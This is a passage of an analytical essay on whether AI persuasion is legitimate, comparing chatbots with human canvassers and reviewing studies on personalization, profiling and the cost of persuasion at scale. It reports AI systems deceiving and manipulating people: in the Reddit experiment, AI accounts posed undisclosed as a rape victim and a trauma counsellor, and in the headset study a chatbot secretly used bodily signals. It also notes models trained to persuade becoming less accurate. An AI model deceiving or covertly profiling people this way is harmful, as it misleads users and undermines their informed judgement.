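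A thief takes a wallet from an unlocked car. When the police catch him, he proves that another thief was a minute behind him, so the owner would have lost the wallet anyway. He still stole the wallet, though his contribution to the loss may be smaller in one sense.

This case fails premise 3 because the other theft would also have been wrong. But suppose the person a minute behind was a charity collector, and the owner would gladly have given her everything in the wallet. The owner would then have lost the same money legitimately. That doesn't make the theft legitimate, because the thief didn't ask. Similarly, if a chatbot persuaded Maria by lying, the change in her values isn't legitimate just because an honest volunteer would have persuaded her the following week.

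The defender can answer that a thief and a collector also differ in what they do, since only the collector asks. This answer is right for the same reason as the earlier one. It commits the defender to examining what the chatbot did, and what the volunteer would have achieved then matters little.

Whether another thief would have taken the wallet does matter for some purposes. If thieves pass the car every minute, catching one won't protect the next wallet, so the owner should lock the door. Similarly, if human campaigners would have spread the same false claims about assisted dying, banning the chatbot may not leave the public better informed. Knowing what would have happened without the chatbot helps to estimate how much harm it added and what removing it would achieve, but doesn't show that it did nothing wrong.

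### What a human persuader brings

A comparison that matches only the words and their effect can leave out other things a human speaker brings to a conversation. If the hospice volunteer tells Maria something false, Maria can complain to the hospice, and the volunteer may lose her position. With a chatbot, it may be unclear who is responsible. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* discusses events that no human controlled or could have predicted, for which nobody may be responsible under existing rules, and explains how a new law could fill the gap. Such a law could make a company answer for what its chatbot tells people, just as the hospice answers for its volunteers. Responsibility can also be unclear with human persuasion, plenty of which comes from anonymous leaflets and unsigned posts.

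So accountability doesn't automatically distinguish human persuaders from AI ones, but a fair comparison has to match them on it. Maria has more protection against a chatbot whose maker must correct its mistakes than against an anonymous leaflet, but less against a chatbot secretly working for a campaign than against a volunteer wearing a name badge.

Human persuaders often have something at stake too. According to *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, voters can take a visit from a human campaigner as a sign of conviction or civic commitment, even when the visit is strategic. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2024) argues that a persuasive chatbot takes essentially no emotional or physical risk. *AI and My Values* (2026) makes a similar point about relationships, where both people's vulnerability helps hold them to account. It adds that people can often recognise human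 motives such as status or money. In its study, 65% of participants accepted that AI can understand human values, but only 35% believed it can have them.

But having a stake can also be a drawback. A landlord's large stake in rent control is a reason to be careful with his arguments against it, and people prefer judges to have no stake in a case. A stake can still be evidence of sincerity. A volunteer who gives up her Saturdays to knock on doors probably believes what she is saying, whereas a chatbot can easily produce a passionate paragraph for either side. Maria would be wrong to treat the chatbot's passion as a sign of sincerity. But if she ignores the passion and checks the evidence, the chatbot's lack of a stake shouldn't make her conclusion less legitimate.

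The most interesting difference may be that a human persuader can change her mind. Maria might tell the volunteer about a patient who felt pressure from his family to die, and the volunteer might go home less sure of her view. The Taipei Times piece argues that a chatbot is unlikely to be persuadable in this sense, though a user may get it to concede a point for the rest of a conversation. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, holds that giving people reasons on moral matters is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, argue that chatbots lack the moral and rational capacities needed for respect between persons. On that view, a chatbot can't respect Maria by giving her reasons, even if the reasons are good.

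A book can persuade its readers legitimately even if its author is dead and can't reply. A canvasser reading from a script may be no more open to persuasion than a book, but Maria can still learn from either. The lack of openness becomes a problem when a chatbot implies that it is open to persuasion, by telling Maria that she has really made it think. If she softens her position in return for this empty concession, the chatbot has influenced her partly by pretence.

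Talking to voters can also change the activists who do it. Pack, in *Canvassing*, describes a preprint by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman on campaigns that trained American activists to hold long, two-way conversations with voters. The activists became less hostile toward the other party, enough to reverse more than a decade's rise in that hostility. Pack cautions that this is a single early study from one country. Still, if a campaign replaced its activists with chatbots and moved voters just as far, this benefit would presumably disappear. That would be a loss for the activists and perhaps for politics as a whole, but it wouldn't give Maria a complaint about how the chatbot persuaded her.

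### The better teacher

Failing the check doesn't make a shift illegitimate, either. Suppose an ethics teacher at a nursing college moves her students' views on assisted dying by an average of 14 points over a term, some toward it and some away from it, while other teachers' students move by 7. She explains the arguments unusually well, makes students defend the side they reject, and gives no extra marks for agreeing with her. An ordinary teacher would not have produced the same shift, so premise 2 is false, but that is no reason to think she did anything wrong.

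The parity argument gives conditions that are supposed to be enough for legitimacy, so a shift that fails one of them isn't necessarily illegitimate. For example, the first person to publish a new moral argument may legitimately change minds that nobody else could have changed, because nobody else had thought of it.

The teacher would pass if we compared her with the best teachers in the world instead of ordinary ones. But by the same reasoning, we could compare a cult leader with the most successful cult leaders, and he would pass too. Both shift people's values further than ordinary humans do, so we can't tell them apart by the size of the shift.

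Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish between preference change in general, permissible preference change and outright manipulation. Sharma and colleagues draw a similar line in their study of chatbot conversations. They don't count a change of view as a distortion when someone reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents her values. The teacher's students would meet this standard. But the feeling of authenticity isn't enough on its own, since a cult member may have it too. It would help to know whether the students ever had a chance to hear the best case against their new view, and whether they can state it.

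Some of the best uses of persuasive AI look more like teaching. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), AI conversations debunked conspiracy theories about events such as the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Two months after that attempt, a gunman was found hiding on Trump's property, and the researchers found evidence that the earlier debunking had affected conspiratorial thinking about the new event. Teachers hope for this kind of transfer, but it doesn't prove that the teaching was good. In an exploratory analysis, Costello and colleagues found that promoting one conspiracy theory also increased belief in others.

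Failing the check can still justify an investigation, partly for the reasons Tarsney gives for holding AI to a stricter standard. If a college noticed that one teacher's students changed their views twice as much as other students did, it might reasonably send someone to watch a lesson.

*Constructive Alignment* describes limits on influence. One caps the total distance between a person's preferences and the baseline over a period, and another caps how far the system may shift them in a single step. Limits strict enough to restrain a cult leader would also restrain an ethics teacher. The paper is mainly concerned with large or rapid shifts that the system itself drives, especially when they leave people worse off. But whether the teacher's students are worse off is a moral question, and measuring how far their preferences moved can't answer it.

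### A diagnosis of cause

The parity argument can still help identify what produced a shift. Suppose the campaign's chatbot moves nurses like Maria by 12 points (the numbers here are invented). If the shift is still 12 points when the chatbot has a human name, the nurses aren't deferring to it because it is a machine. A volunteer who types her own arguments moves them by 6 points, and so does the chatbot when researchers limit it to the volunteer's length and speed. About half the original shift then seems to depend on how much the chatbot writes and how fast. Limiting the length and speed of its replies would therefore probably reduce its influence more than changing its name.

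None of these figures shows whether the 6 points or the other 6 were legitimate. The volunteer may have frightened the nurses with an invented story, and the chatbot may have used its extra length to explain the safeguards in the proposed law. To find out, someone has to read the conversations, check the claims and look for what each persuader left out.

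## Personalization: fitting the argument to the person

A campaign's chatbot might tell Maria, the nurse, about the safeguards in an assisted dying law, and tell a colleague on the same ward about patients' freedom to choose. Maria may have asked about safeguards. Or the chatbot may have drawn on a conversation from months earlier, which revealed that she once gave a patient the wrong dose and still dreads mistakes that nobody can undo. People call both personalization. Any good human persuader would answer Maria's question, but many would hesitate to exploit her old mistake.

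### Responding, profiling and audience training

**Responding** means answering what a person says in the conversation. If Maria is afraid that families will put pressure on patients, a good persuader addresses that fear. Good human persuaders do this too, because ignoring her worry would be impolite and make them less persuasive.

**Profiling** means using information that a person didn't knowingly offer to the persuader. It might come from a database, her old social media posts, a sensor on her wrist, or something she told a chatbot while asking for help with a letter. Human persuaders do this too, on a smaller scale. Salespeople look at customers' shoes, and campaigns give canvassers lists of voters.

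**Audience training** means adjusting a system based on which messages persuaded earlier people, especially people like the one it is talking to. The human counterpart is experience, such as what a professional canvasser learns from thousands of conversations. But she forgets most of those conversations and usually has to guess from people's reactions whether she changed their minds. A campaign office that tests two versions of a letter before sending it out is probably a closer match than any one person.

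A single reply can draw on all of these, so researchers have to add them separately to find out what each contributes.

### Six facts about an opponent

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* tested profiling in live debates. In the study, 900 Americans spent ten minutes arguing by text about questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers chose each person's side at random. Each person debated either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the conditions, the opponent saw six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. People rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

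| Opponent | Odds of ending closer to the opponent's view, compared with facing a human who had no data | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the six facts | 81% higher | 26% to 161% higher |
| GPT-4 without them | 22% higher | 16% lower to 77% higher |
| Human with them | 16% lower | 42% lower to 23% higher |

An 81% increase in odds is smaller than it sounds. Suppose half of the people who debated an uninformed human ended above some level of agreement, which is odds of 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 81%, to 1.81 to 1, would put about 64% (1.81 / 2.81) above that level.

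The 81% also doesn't measure what the data added, because it compares GPT-4 with the data to humans without it. The original article reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in their September 2026 *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the data raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data may have helped a lot or not at all.

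The correction retains the claim that GPT-4 used the data more effectively than humans did. A rough calculation from the reported intervals puts this difference on the border of statistical significance. The comparison also put the humans at a disadvantage, because they had four minutes to write an opening argument and no extra time to work out how a stranger's age and job might relate to their views on a topic such as school uniforms.

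### Tens of thousands of conversations

A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, found a smaller benefit. In it, 76,977 UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The study had no human persuaders, unlike the comparisons with political consultants and champion debaters that Kobi Hackenburg also led.

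To personalize the chatbots, the researchers gave some models a person's initial rating and her written explanation of it. They trained others on conversations paired with this information and nine further details, such as age and party. Averaged over all methods, personalization added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). Chatbots without personalization moved people 8.5 points, so the gain was about 5%. No method added more than one point in any of the three experiments.

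| Change to the chatbot | Points added |
|---|---|
| Personal data about the user | 0.4 |
| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A model that picks the most persuasive reply, added to open models | 2.3 |
| The same, added to companies' own models | 0.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 |

The **reward model**, which picks the chatbot's replies, is an example of audience training. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how much each person's views had changed. It learned to predict from the dialogue so far how much a possible reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Small open models can often run on a laptop, so this kind of audience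 training isn't limited to large companies.

But the reward model learned mostly what persuades people in general. When the researchers also gave it personal data, so that it could learn what persuades people like Maria, the extra gain was again under a point. And for the companies' own models, which most people use, the reward model added only slightly more than personal data did. So the gap between the effects of training and personalization depends partly on the starting model.

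The stronger methods made the chatbots less accurate. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to rely on facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims in the open models by 2.2 percentage points. The false claims look more like a by-product of training and instructing a system to persuade than the reason people were persuaded, since telling a large Llama model to make things up produced more false claims but no more persuasion. A canvasser can also drift into using a dubious statistic because it works on doorsteps, though she might notice that it's dubious.

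*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared personalized and generic arguments more directly. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans in total, GPT-4 argued against each person's view of immigration or of teachers' political opinions in the classroom. Some people read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their survey answers. A third group had a six-turn argument with the model, and a fourth had a **motivational interview**, in which the model asked questions to help them find their own reasons to change.

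The messages and conversations mostly moved people by 2.5 to 4 points. The personalized message and the argument both did about as well as the generic message. The motivational interview tended to do worst, and on immigration it had no detectable effect. The interview is probably the purest form of responding, because the model worked with what the person said and added no information. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that instructing a model to use deep canvassing, which relies heavily on listening, made it less persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Listening well doesn't seem to make up for offering little information, at least when the persuader is an AI.

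### A chatbot that receives heart-rate data

Profiling can also use information that people don't know they are giving off. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. The headset measured their heart rate and pupil size. In two of the conversations, the model received summaries of these measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it without saying so. The researchers told people about the sensing only after the first two conversations.

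While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it received the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, people moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position on a 7-point scale (0.06 to 1.07) when it received the signals. They moved at least one point toward its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

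The chatbot may not have read anyone's feelings, though. It received the signals and the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt either together or not at all. When it had both, it asked fewer questions and made more plain assertions. Perhaps the instructions made it more assertive, and people found that persuasive. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the signals from that of the instructions. They could do so by giving the chatbot somebody else's heartbeat. If it persuaded people just as well, their own heartbeats would not have contributed to the effect.

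After people learned about the sensing, the signals no longer clearly affected how persuasive they found the chatbot, but there was no sign that their opinions moved less. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the studies. With only 24 people, *Sensed but Not Told* needed an estimate of about half a point on its 7-point scale, or about 8 points out of 100, to reach significance. If the true effect were as small as the 0.43 points in the large study, a significant result from an experiment this small would have to overestimate it about twentyfold. Bodily signals may be more useful than age and party, but a significant result from so few people can't establish that.

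Argyle and colleagues, by contrast, could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points. A 5% gain on an effect of 3 points would be 0.15 points, far too small for their study to detect. Their result is therefore compatible with the small benefit found by Hackenburg and colleagues.

The studies disagree more about whether conversation helps. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message moved people 6.1 points and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.9 points more, a gain of about half. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain, but their conversations lasted a few minutes at most, and a gain of half on a 3-point effect would be 1.5 points, right at the limit of what they could detect. Even a clear advantage for conversation wouldn't all come from responding to the person, since a longer exchange also leaves room for more facts.

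Profiling is also likely to add little, because it helps only if different people need different arguments and the campaign can tell from its data who needs which. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the population moves 10 points on hearing about safeguards and 8 on hearing about freedom, and the other half does the reverse. A campaign that gives everyone the same argument gets 9 points on average. Always choosing the better argument for each person would raise this to 10. If age and party let the campaign guess correctly 60% of the time, it gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2 points, only 0.2 more than with a single argument.

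Personalization might help more when the persuader can say very little. GPT-4 could use only one or two sentences per stage in the debates about questions like school uniforms, and the chatbot in the headset study could use at most two per reply. A persuader with two sentences has to pick the right argument, while one with 300 words can include several and let the listener find the one that matters to her. This would explain why those two studies produced the largest estimates, but it is only a guess, and nobody seems to have varied message length and personal data together.

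The model also has to use the data well. Argyle and colleagues summarised the main argument of each message and found that the generic and personalized versions made much the same arguments. In the debates, by contrast, the researchers suspect that the data changed which issues GPT-4 raised, though they haven't shown this. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* also found no advantage for GPT-4's personalized messages, and suggests the model may have misjudged what particular groups believe. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, warn against concluding from their result that personalization can't work, and expect better models or methods to show some benefit.

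### The Reddit experiment

Paid volunteers know they are being studied. Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to see what AI could do in ordinary life, so they tested it on people without telling them.

They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders awards a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. *Can AI Change Your View* (2025), the researchers' draft report of their results, says that AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. For some posts, another model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The system then wrote 16 replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a delay meant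 to look natural.

| Who commented | Share of comments that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI using the inferred profile | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI using only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The draft also ranks the AI with profiles above 98% of the forum's expert users, meaning regular commenters who had won at least 30 deltas.

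Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and the moderators say in their notice to users, CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), that they would have refused permission. According to the notice, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators also say that the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but that the researchers switched to personalized ones without consulting it, so the profiling apparently had no ethical review.

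Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers defended the study by saying that disclosure would have made it impossible and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers later apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data.

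Ethics aside, the figures are weak evidence. The researchers excluded every post that its author or someone else later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If people whose minds hadn't changed were more likely to lose interest and delete their posts, the AI's success rate would look too high. The technology site The Decoder counts 137 deltas for 1,783 AI comments, or about 8%. That rate isn't directly comparable with the draft's rates, since many of the comments were presumably follow-ups, but it shows how much the result depends on what one counts.

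The 3% figure for humans covers everyone who commented, including people who spent little time on their replies, whereas the AI posted the best of 16 attempts and skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events. The comparison with experts is fairer, but experts choose which posts to answer, and users can award a delta for changing their mind or just for a detail they concede. The false identities are a bigger problem, because users may have awarded some of the deltas for invented testimony.

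Users never raised concerns about the accounts, which the draft takes as a sign of how well AI can blend in. But the moderators had to reassure people that the forum's rules allowed them to discuss fake accounts under the notice, which suggests that users normally had reason to keep such suspicions to themselves. Reddit had also removed some of the accounts earlier for breaking its terms.

The draft is good evidence that AI accounts can win deltas from people who don't know the accounts are AI. It is weak evidence that AI outperforms nearly every expert, and it offers hardly any evidence that profiling helps. The profile added about one percentage point to the success rate, and a rough calculation gives an interval from 7 points lower to 10 points higher. Copying comments that had won deltas seems to have made the AI less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no clear benefit from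 training models to imitate successful conversations.

### Why a small effect can still matter

Suppose the campaign's file on Maria adds half a point to the chatbot's effect on her rating. If we ignore differences of less than a point, the chatbot counts as equally persuasive with or without the file, and a human volunteer with no file might match it. But the parity argument requires the human and AI routes to differ only in their source, and the file changes the conversation between Maria and the chatbot even if it barely changes her rating.

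The chatbot has information about the wrong dose and perhaps about Maria's debts and divorce, but she doesn't know who wrote its instructions or what it has told other people. An imbalance like this isn't always wrong. Maria's doctor knows much more about her than she knows about the doctor, but the doctor has a duty to use that knowledge for Maria's benefit, while the chatbot uses its information to benefit the campaign.

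The targeting is also hidden. The chatbot raises irreversible mistakes because they are important to Maria, but she takes them to be an important part of the debate. Even if everything it says is true and relevant, she may get a distorted picture, because it chose its points based on her fears instead of the evidence. If a volunteer said, "You told me about that patient, so let me start there," Maria would understand why she was hearing this argument and could allow for it.

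A persuader can use a profile to tailor how it presents itself as well as what it argues. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, 1,000 people talked to AI assistants with different personalities and opinions. They preferred the assistants that shared their opinions and found them more trustworthy. A chatbot that knows Maria's politics could pretend to share them, then pretend to hold the opposite views when it talks to her colleague. People think poorly of human campaigners who do this.

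Telling people about the profile may not be enough. One participant in *Sensed but Not Told* knew the chatbot was using bodily signals but couldn't tell how. The researchers recommend a constant indicator that the data is in use, a switch that actually removes it, and a log of what the model received. An intent disclosure could also list the facts the chatbot has about Maria and explain why it chose its arguments, though few campaigns would volunteer this.

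The last difference is that other people have no shared text to answer. If a campaign prints a leaflet, its opponents can reply, a journalist can check the figures, and Maria and her colleague can argue about it in the staff room. But if the chatbot tells Maria that the law will apply to very few patients and tells her colleague that it will help thousands, neither will notice the contradiction unless they compare conversations. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* similarly warns that a chatbot giving medical advice may place each user in a "privately configured environment" that is harder to inspect than a page of search results.

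Any private conversation has this problem to some extent, even one with a chatbot that knows nothing about its user. Profiling makes it worse because the differences between conversations become deliberate. The opponents' best reply to Maria would address whatever the chatbot left out when tailoring its argument to her, but they don't know what that was. A journalist who tests the chatbot will see the version meant for journalists, not the one Maria saw.

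This also limits what researchers can learn from an average. Researchers who fact-check a thousand conversations may find few false claims and miss that anxious people heard only about safeguards and confident people only about freedom.

### Friends, priests and canvassers

A defender of the chatbot can reply that people have always tailored their arguments. Maria's best friend knows what will move her, a priest may know her worst secrets, and a canvasser may arrive with her age and voting record on his phone. Argyle and colleagues even suggest that personal information might matter more between people, because using it creates a bond, so human tailoring may be more powerful than the chatbot's.

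This reply seems completely right about responding. A chatbot that answers the worry Maria has just described does what a considerate person would do, and a generic speech would often serve her worse. Teachers also adapt to their students, and nobody thinks a lesson would be more legitimate if it ignored what the class found confusing.

The friend is a less convincing precedent for profiling. Maria knows him about as well as he knows her, including which subjects make him unreasonable. She can ask why he brought up the wrong dose. If she learned that a campaign was paying him to bring it up, she would probably feel betrayed, even if the argument was good. Their friendship makes his tailoring acceptable, and the chatbot tailors its argument without one.

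The priest does have one-sided knowledge, but strict rules limit how he can use it. Catholic canon law forbids a confessor to use what he hears in confession to the penitent's detriment. Doctors and lawyers have similar duties of confidentiality. People evidently found it risky to let someone who knew their secrets also influence their decisions, so they developed rules to limit the risk. Anyone who defends the chatbot by citing the priest should accept similar rules for the chatbot.

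The canvasser is the defender's best example. If he reads Maria's file before she opens the door and never mentions it, he knows about her while she knows little about him, the targeting is hidden, and the conversation leaves no written record. He and the chatbot seem about equally open to criticism. The objection is therefore to secret profiling, whether by a person or an AI.

Human and AI persuaders still differ in practice. A canvasser who notices that his campaign promises opposite things on neighbouring streets can complain, quit or call a newspaper. A campaign that uses chatbots needs fewer people who could do this. But nobody records what canvassers say on doorsteps, while a chatbot's operator can keep every conversation, along with the instructions and personal data the chatbot used. If auditors could read those records, and Maria could read her own, the chatbot's tailoring might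 be easier to check than the canvasser's.

Maria could also choose to be profiled. Suppose she gives a chatbot her diary, tells it to find the weakest points in her opposition to assisted dying, and asks it to explain why it picked each argument. It would know far more about her than any canvasser does, and might change her mind more than a canvasser would. But she would know what information it had and what it was trying to do, and she could take the diary back. The Reddit users had asked only for people to challenge their opinions, and nobody asked them whether a machine could read their old posts first.

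## Scale: when the same act is repeated millions of times

Suppose the campaign's chatbot behaves as well as the best human volunteer. It tells Maria, the nurse, who it works for, mentions the strongest points on the other side, and uses only what she chooses to tell it. A volunteer who did this would have done nothing wrong. But a volunteer might have twenty such conversations in a week, while the chatbot could have a million, and those million may be unacceptable as a whole even if each conversation is acceptable.

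Scale has several parts, and a persuader can have some without the others. A television advert reaches millions of people but costs a lot to broadcast, while a mother can repeat her opinions for years but only to two people. AI conversations cost little, they can reach many people, and one person can have many of them. They may also be correlated, meaning that a few models influence many people in the same direction.

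### The price of a million conversations

When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with canvassers and debaters, the policy conversations lasted about 14 minutes. A million of them would take about 233,000 hours, or about 130 years of full-time work for one person. At the generous rate of £140 an hour that the researchers paid canvassers, this would cost about £33 million. Paying the £12 an hour that laypeople earned in the same research would reduce the cost to £2.8 million, and volunteers would work unpaid.

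For AI, the best available cost estimate comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues. Running their chatbot cost about 5 cents per conversation in 2025, or $50,000 per million conversations. But it wrote only about 260 words per conversation, while the AI that beat the canvassers wrote roughly 1,800. At the same price per word, a million of these longer conversations would cost around $340,000, or very roughly £250,000.

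Prices vary widely between models and change quickly, so this figure is rough. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, AI would cost less than a tenth as much as the canvassers, though about as much as the laypeople. With £250,000, a campaign could pay for a million conversations with AI or about 7,700 with canvassers.

The people listening also have to give up 14 minutes each. Hackenburg and colleagues paid them about £12 an hour too, so a million listeners would cost about another £2.8 million, whether a human or an AI did the persuading.

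### Finding people who will talk

Chen, Kalla and colleagues tried to measure the cost of getting people's attention. They first showed that chatbots and campaign videos were about equally persuasive when people had to give them attention. In one experiment, each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state fees at state colleges by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

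The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot. They spent $199.74 on the advertisements and got 55 conversations, which cost $3.68 each including the cost of the AI. If each conversation makes a person 5 percentage points more likely to support the policy, a campaign needs 20 conversations to gain one supporter, which costs about $74. They also tried offering people $1 to talk, and estimated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

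| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, with Meta adverts | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, with Meta adverts and a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper largely because the researchers assumed that the advert would keep only 1% of its effect outside the experiment, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. Viewers at home pay less attention to an advert than participants in an experiment do, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the advert's effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest. With the median answer, the advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and it would be cheaper than every chatbot method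 if it kept just over 2% of its effect. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI is the cheaper way to win votes.

Only 5 cents of the chatbot's $3.68 cost paid for the AI, so making the AI free would have saved about 1%. Most of the money went on finding someone willing to talk, and few were. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. Prolific users were more willing, but the site had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters.

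Newer models have been more persuasive than the videos. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that chatbots raised support for the in-state fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. When the chatbots argued against raising the minimum wage, they changed support by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a campaign advert. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the advert blank, so the researchers had to estimate its effect by adapting a result from their earlier study.

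In these results, the chatbots had about 1.5 and 2.3 times the effect of the human message. David Rand, who worked on a different experiment, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that the effects in that experiment were perhaps three to four times those of a standard political advert. Chen and colleagues point out that such estimates often take the advert's effect from older studies with different participants. If a chatbot's lasting effect grew by half, the $74 would fall to about $49, but people would be no more willing to start a conversation.

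### Campaigns that text back

Political campaigns in the 2026 U.S. midterms are using AI to hold text conversations with many voters. According to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a person nearly always writes and sends the first message, and an AI takes over if the voter replies. Marty Santalucia, whose firm Vector Political offers this service, says that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, between 0.5% and 2% of recipients would exchange ten or more texts.

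Later figures from the same firm fit this estimate. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the firm had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations, about one conversation for every 86 texts. At that rate, a million conversations would take about 86 million texts. Washingtonian's *Why Are Annoying Political Texts Out of Control?* (2024) cites an estimate that Americans received 15 billion political texts in 2022, about 50 per phone, so another 86 million would hardly be noticeable.

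Voters may not keep replying, though. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who sometimes received five political texts a day, told KERA News that they made her "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter, who helps Democratic campaigns with technology, says texting worked until campaigns overused it. If AI makes it cheap to answer voters, campaigns have a reason to send even more texts, and voters may then reply to a smaller share of them.

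The figures also come from a firm that sells the service, and they measure how many conversations took place, not how many people changed their minds. Santalucia told CBS News that his firm had trained an AI to deep canvass. That may not help, since deep canvassing made chatbots less persuasive in the large study of UK adults. Another company, Convos, restricts its AI to material the campaign supplies. This should reduce invented claims, but it probably also keeps out the best arguments for the other side.

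General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT can reach more people because voters start those conversations themselves. Reuters' *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* (2026) quotes an estimate that about 25% of eligible voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. A campaign that can influence the chatbots' answers can reach these voters without paying people to talk to them.

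Some campaigns are trying to do this. Reuters saw a firm's proposal to the campaign of Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The firm recommended publishing hundreds of policy pages designed for chatbots, buying placements on websites that chatbots often cite, and posting on Reddit. It would then keep changing the material until the chatbots' answers matched his platform. The campaign didn't respond to Reuters, and a sales pitch isn't evidence that the method works. But if it does work, a voter may think she is getting a neutral answer when a campaign has shaped it.

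### One person, many conversations

A person can also have the same kind of conversation again and again. Suppose Maria had one every month for a year, and each left the 1.9-point shift that Hackenburg and colleagues still found months later. If those shifts added up, her total shift would be about 23 points. If each conversation only restored what had faded since the last one, the lasting shift would still be about 1.9 points.

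Chatbots could become more or less persuasive with repeated use. Chen, Kalla and colleagues think chatbots will probably become more persuasive as people grow to trust them, but Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. A chatbot might gain influence if it is usually right and lose it if it often misleads its users. But even a reliable chatbot could then use that trust to mislead people about something they can't check.

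### Ten thousand slants or one

Correlated errors can matter even if AI is no more biased than people are. Suppose every persuader has a slant that moves listeners too far toward one side or the other, and these slants average zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. If 10,000 canvassers with independent slants talk to 100 people each, their slants almost cancel out, and the average error across the million listeners will typically be about 0.05 points. If one AI model with a slant of the same typical size talks to all million, the average error will typically be about 5 points.

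More generally, with equal audiences:

**typical error in public opinion = s × √(r + (1 − r) / n)**

Here s is the standard deviation of the slants, n is the number of persuaders, and r is the correlation between them. Five independent models would reduce the typical error from 5 points to 2.2. But if the models learned from similar material and their slants had a correlation of 0.5, the error would be 3.9. Adding more models would help little, since even an unlimited number would leave an error of about 3.5.

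The formula applies to people too. Canvassers who read from the same script may have highly correlated slants, and so may newspapers that depend on the same news agency. This correlation can't be detected by comparing one chatbot with one canvasser.

Jordan Haines of Run for Something, an organisation that encourages people to stand for office, told Marketplace about a real case of shared error. When voters asked chatbots about a race for the transit board in the Denver area, the chatbots often seemed unsure or said that it wasn't a real office. If the voters had asked their neighbours instead, some might have made the same mistake, but probably not all of them. A shared source can spread corrections just as widely, and one candidate responded by getting himself and his opponents onto Ballotpedia, a website about elections, so that chatbots could find the race.

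It is less clear how far the major chatbots push people's opinions in the same direction. Chatbot users' opinions can move the same way because of the available information rather than the models, as the search group in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues suggests.

### Why a million conversations might change little

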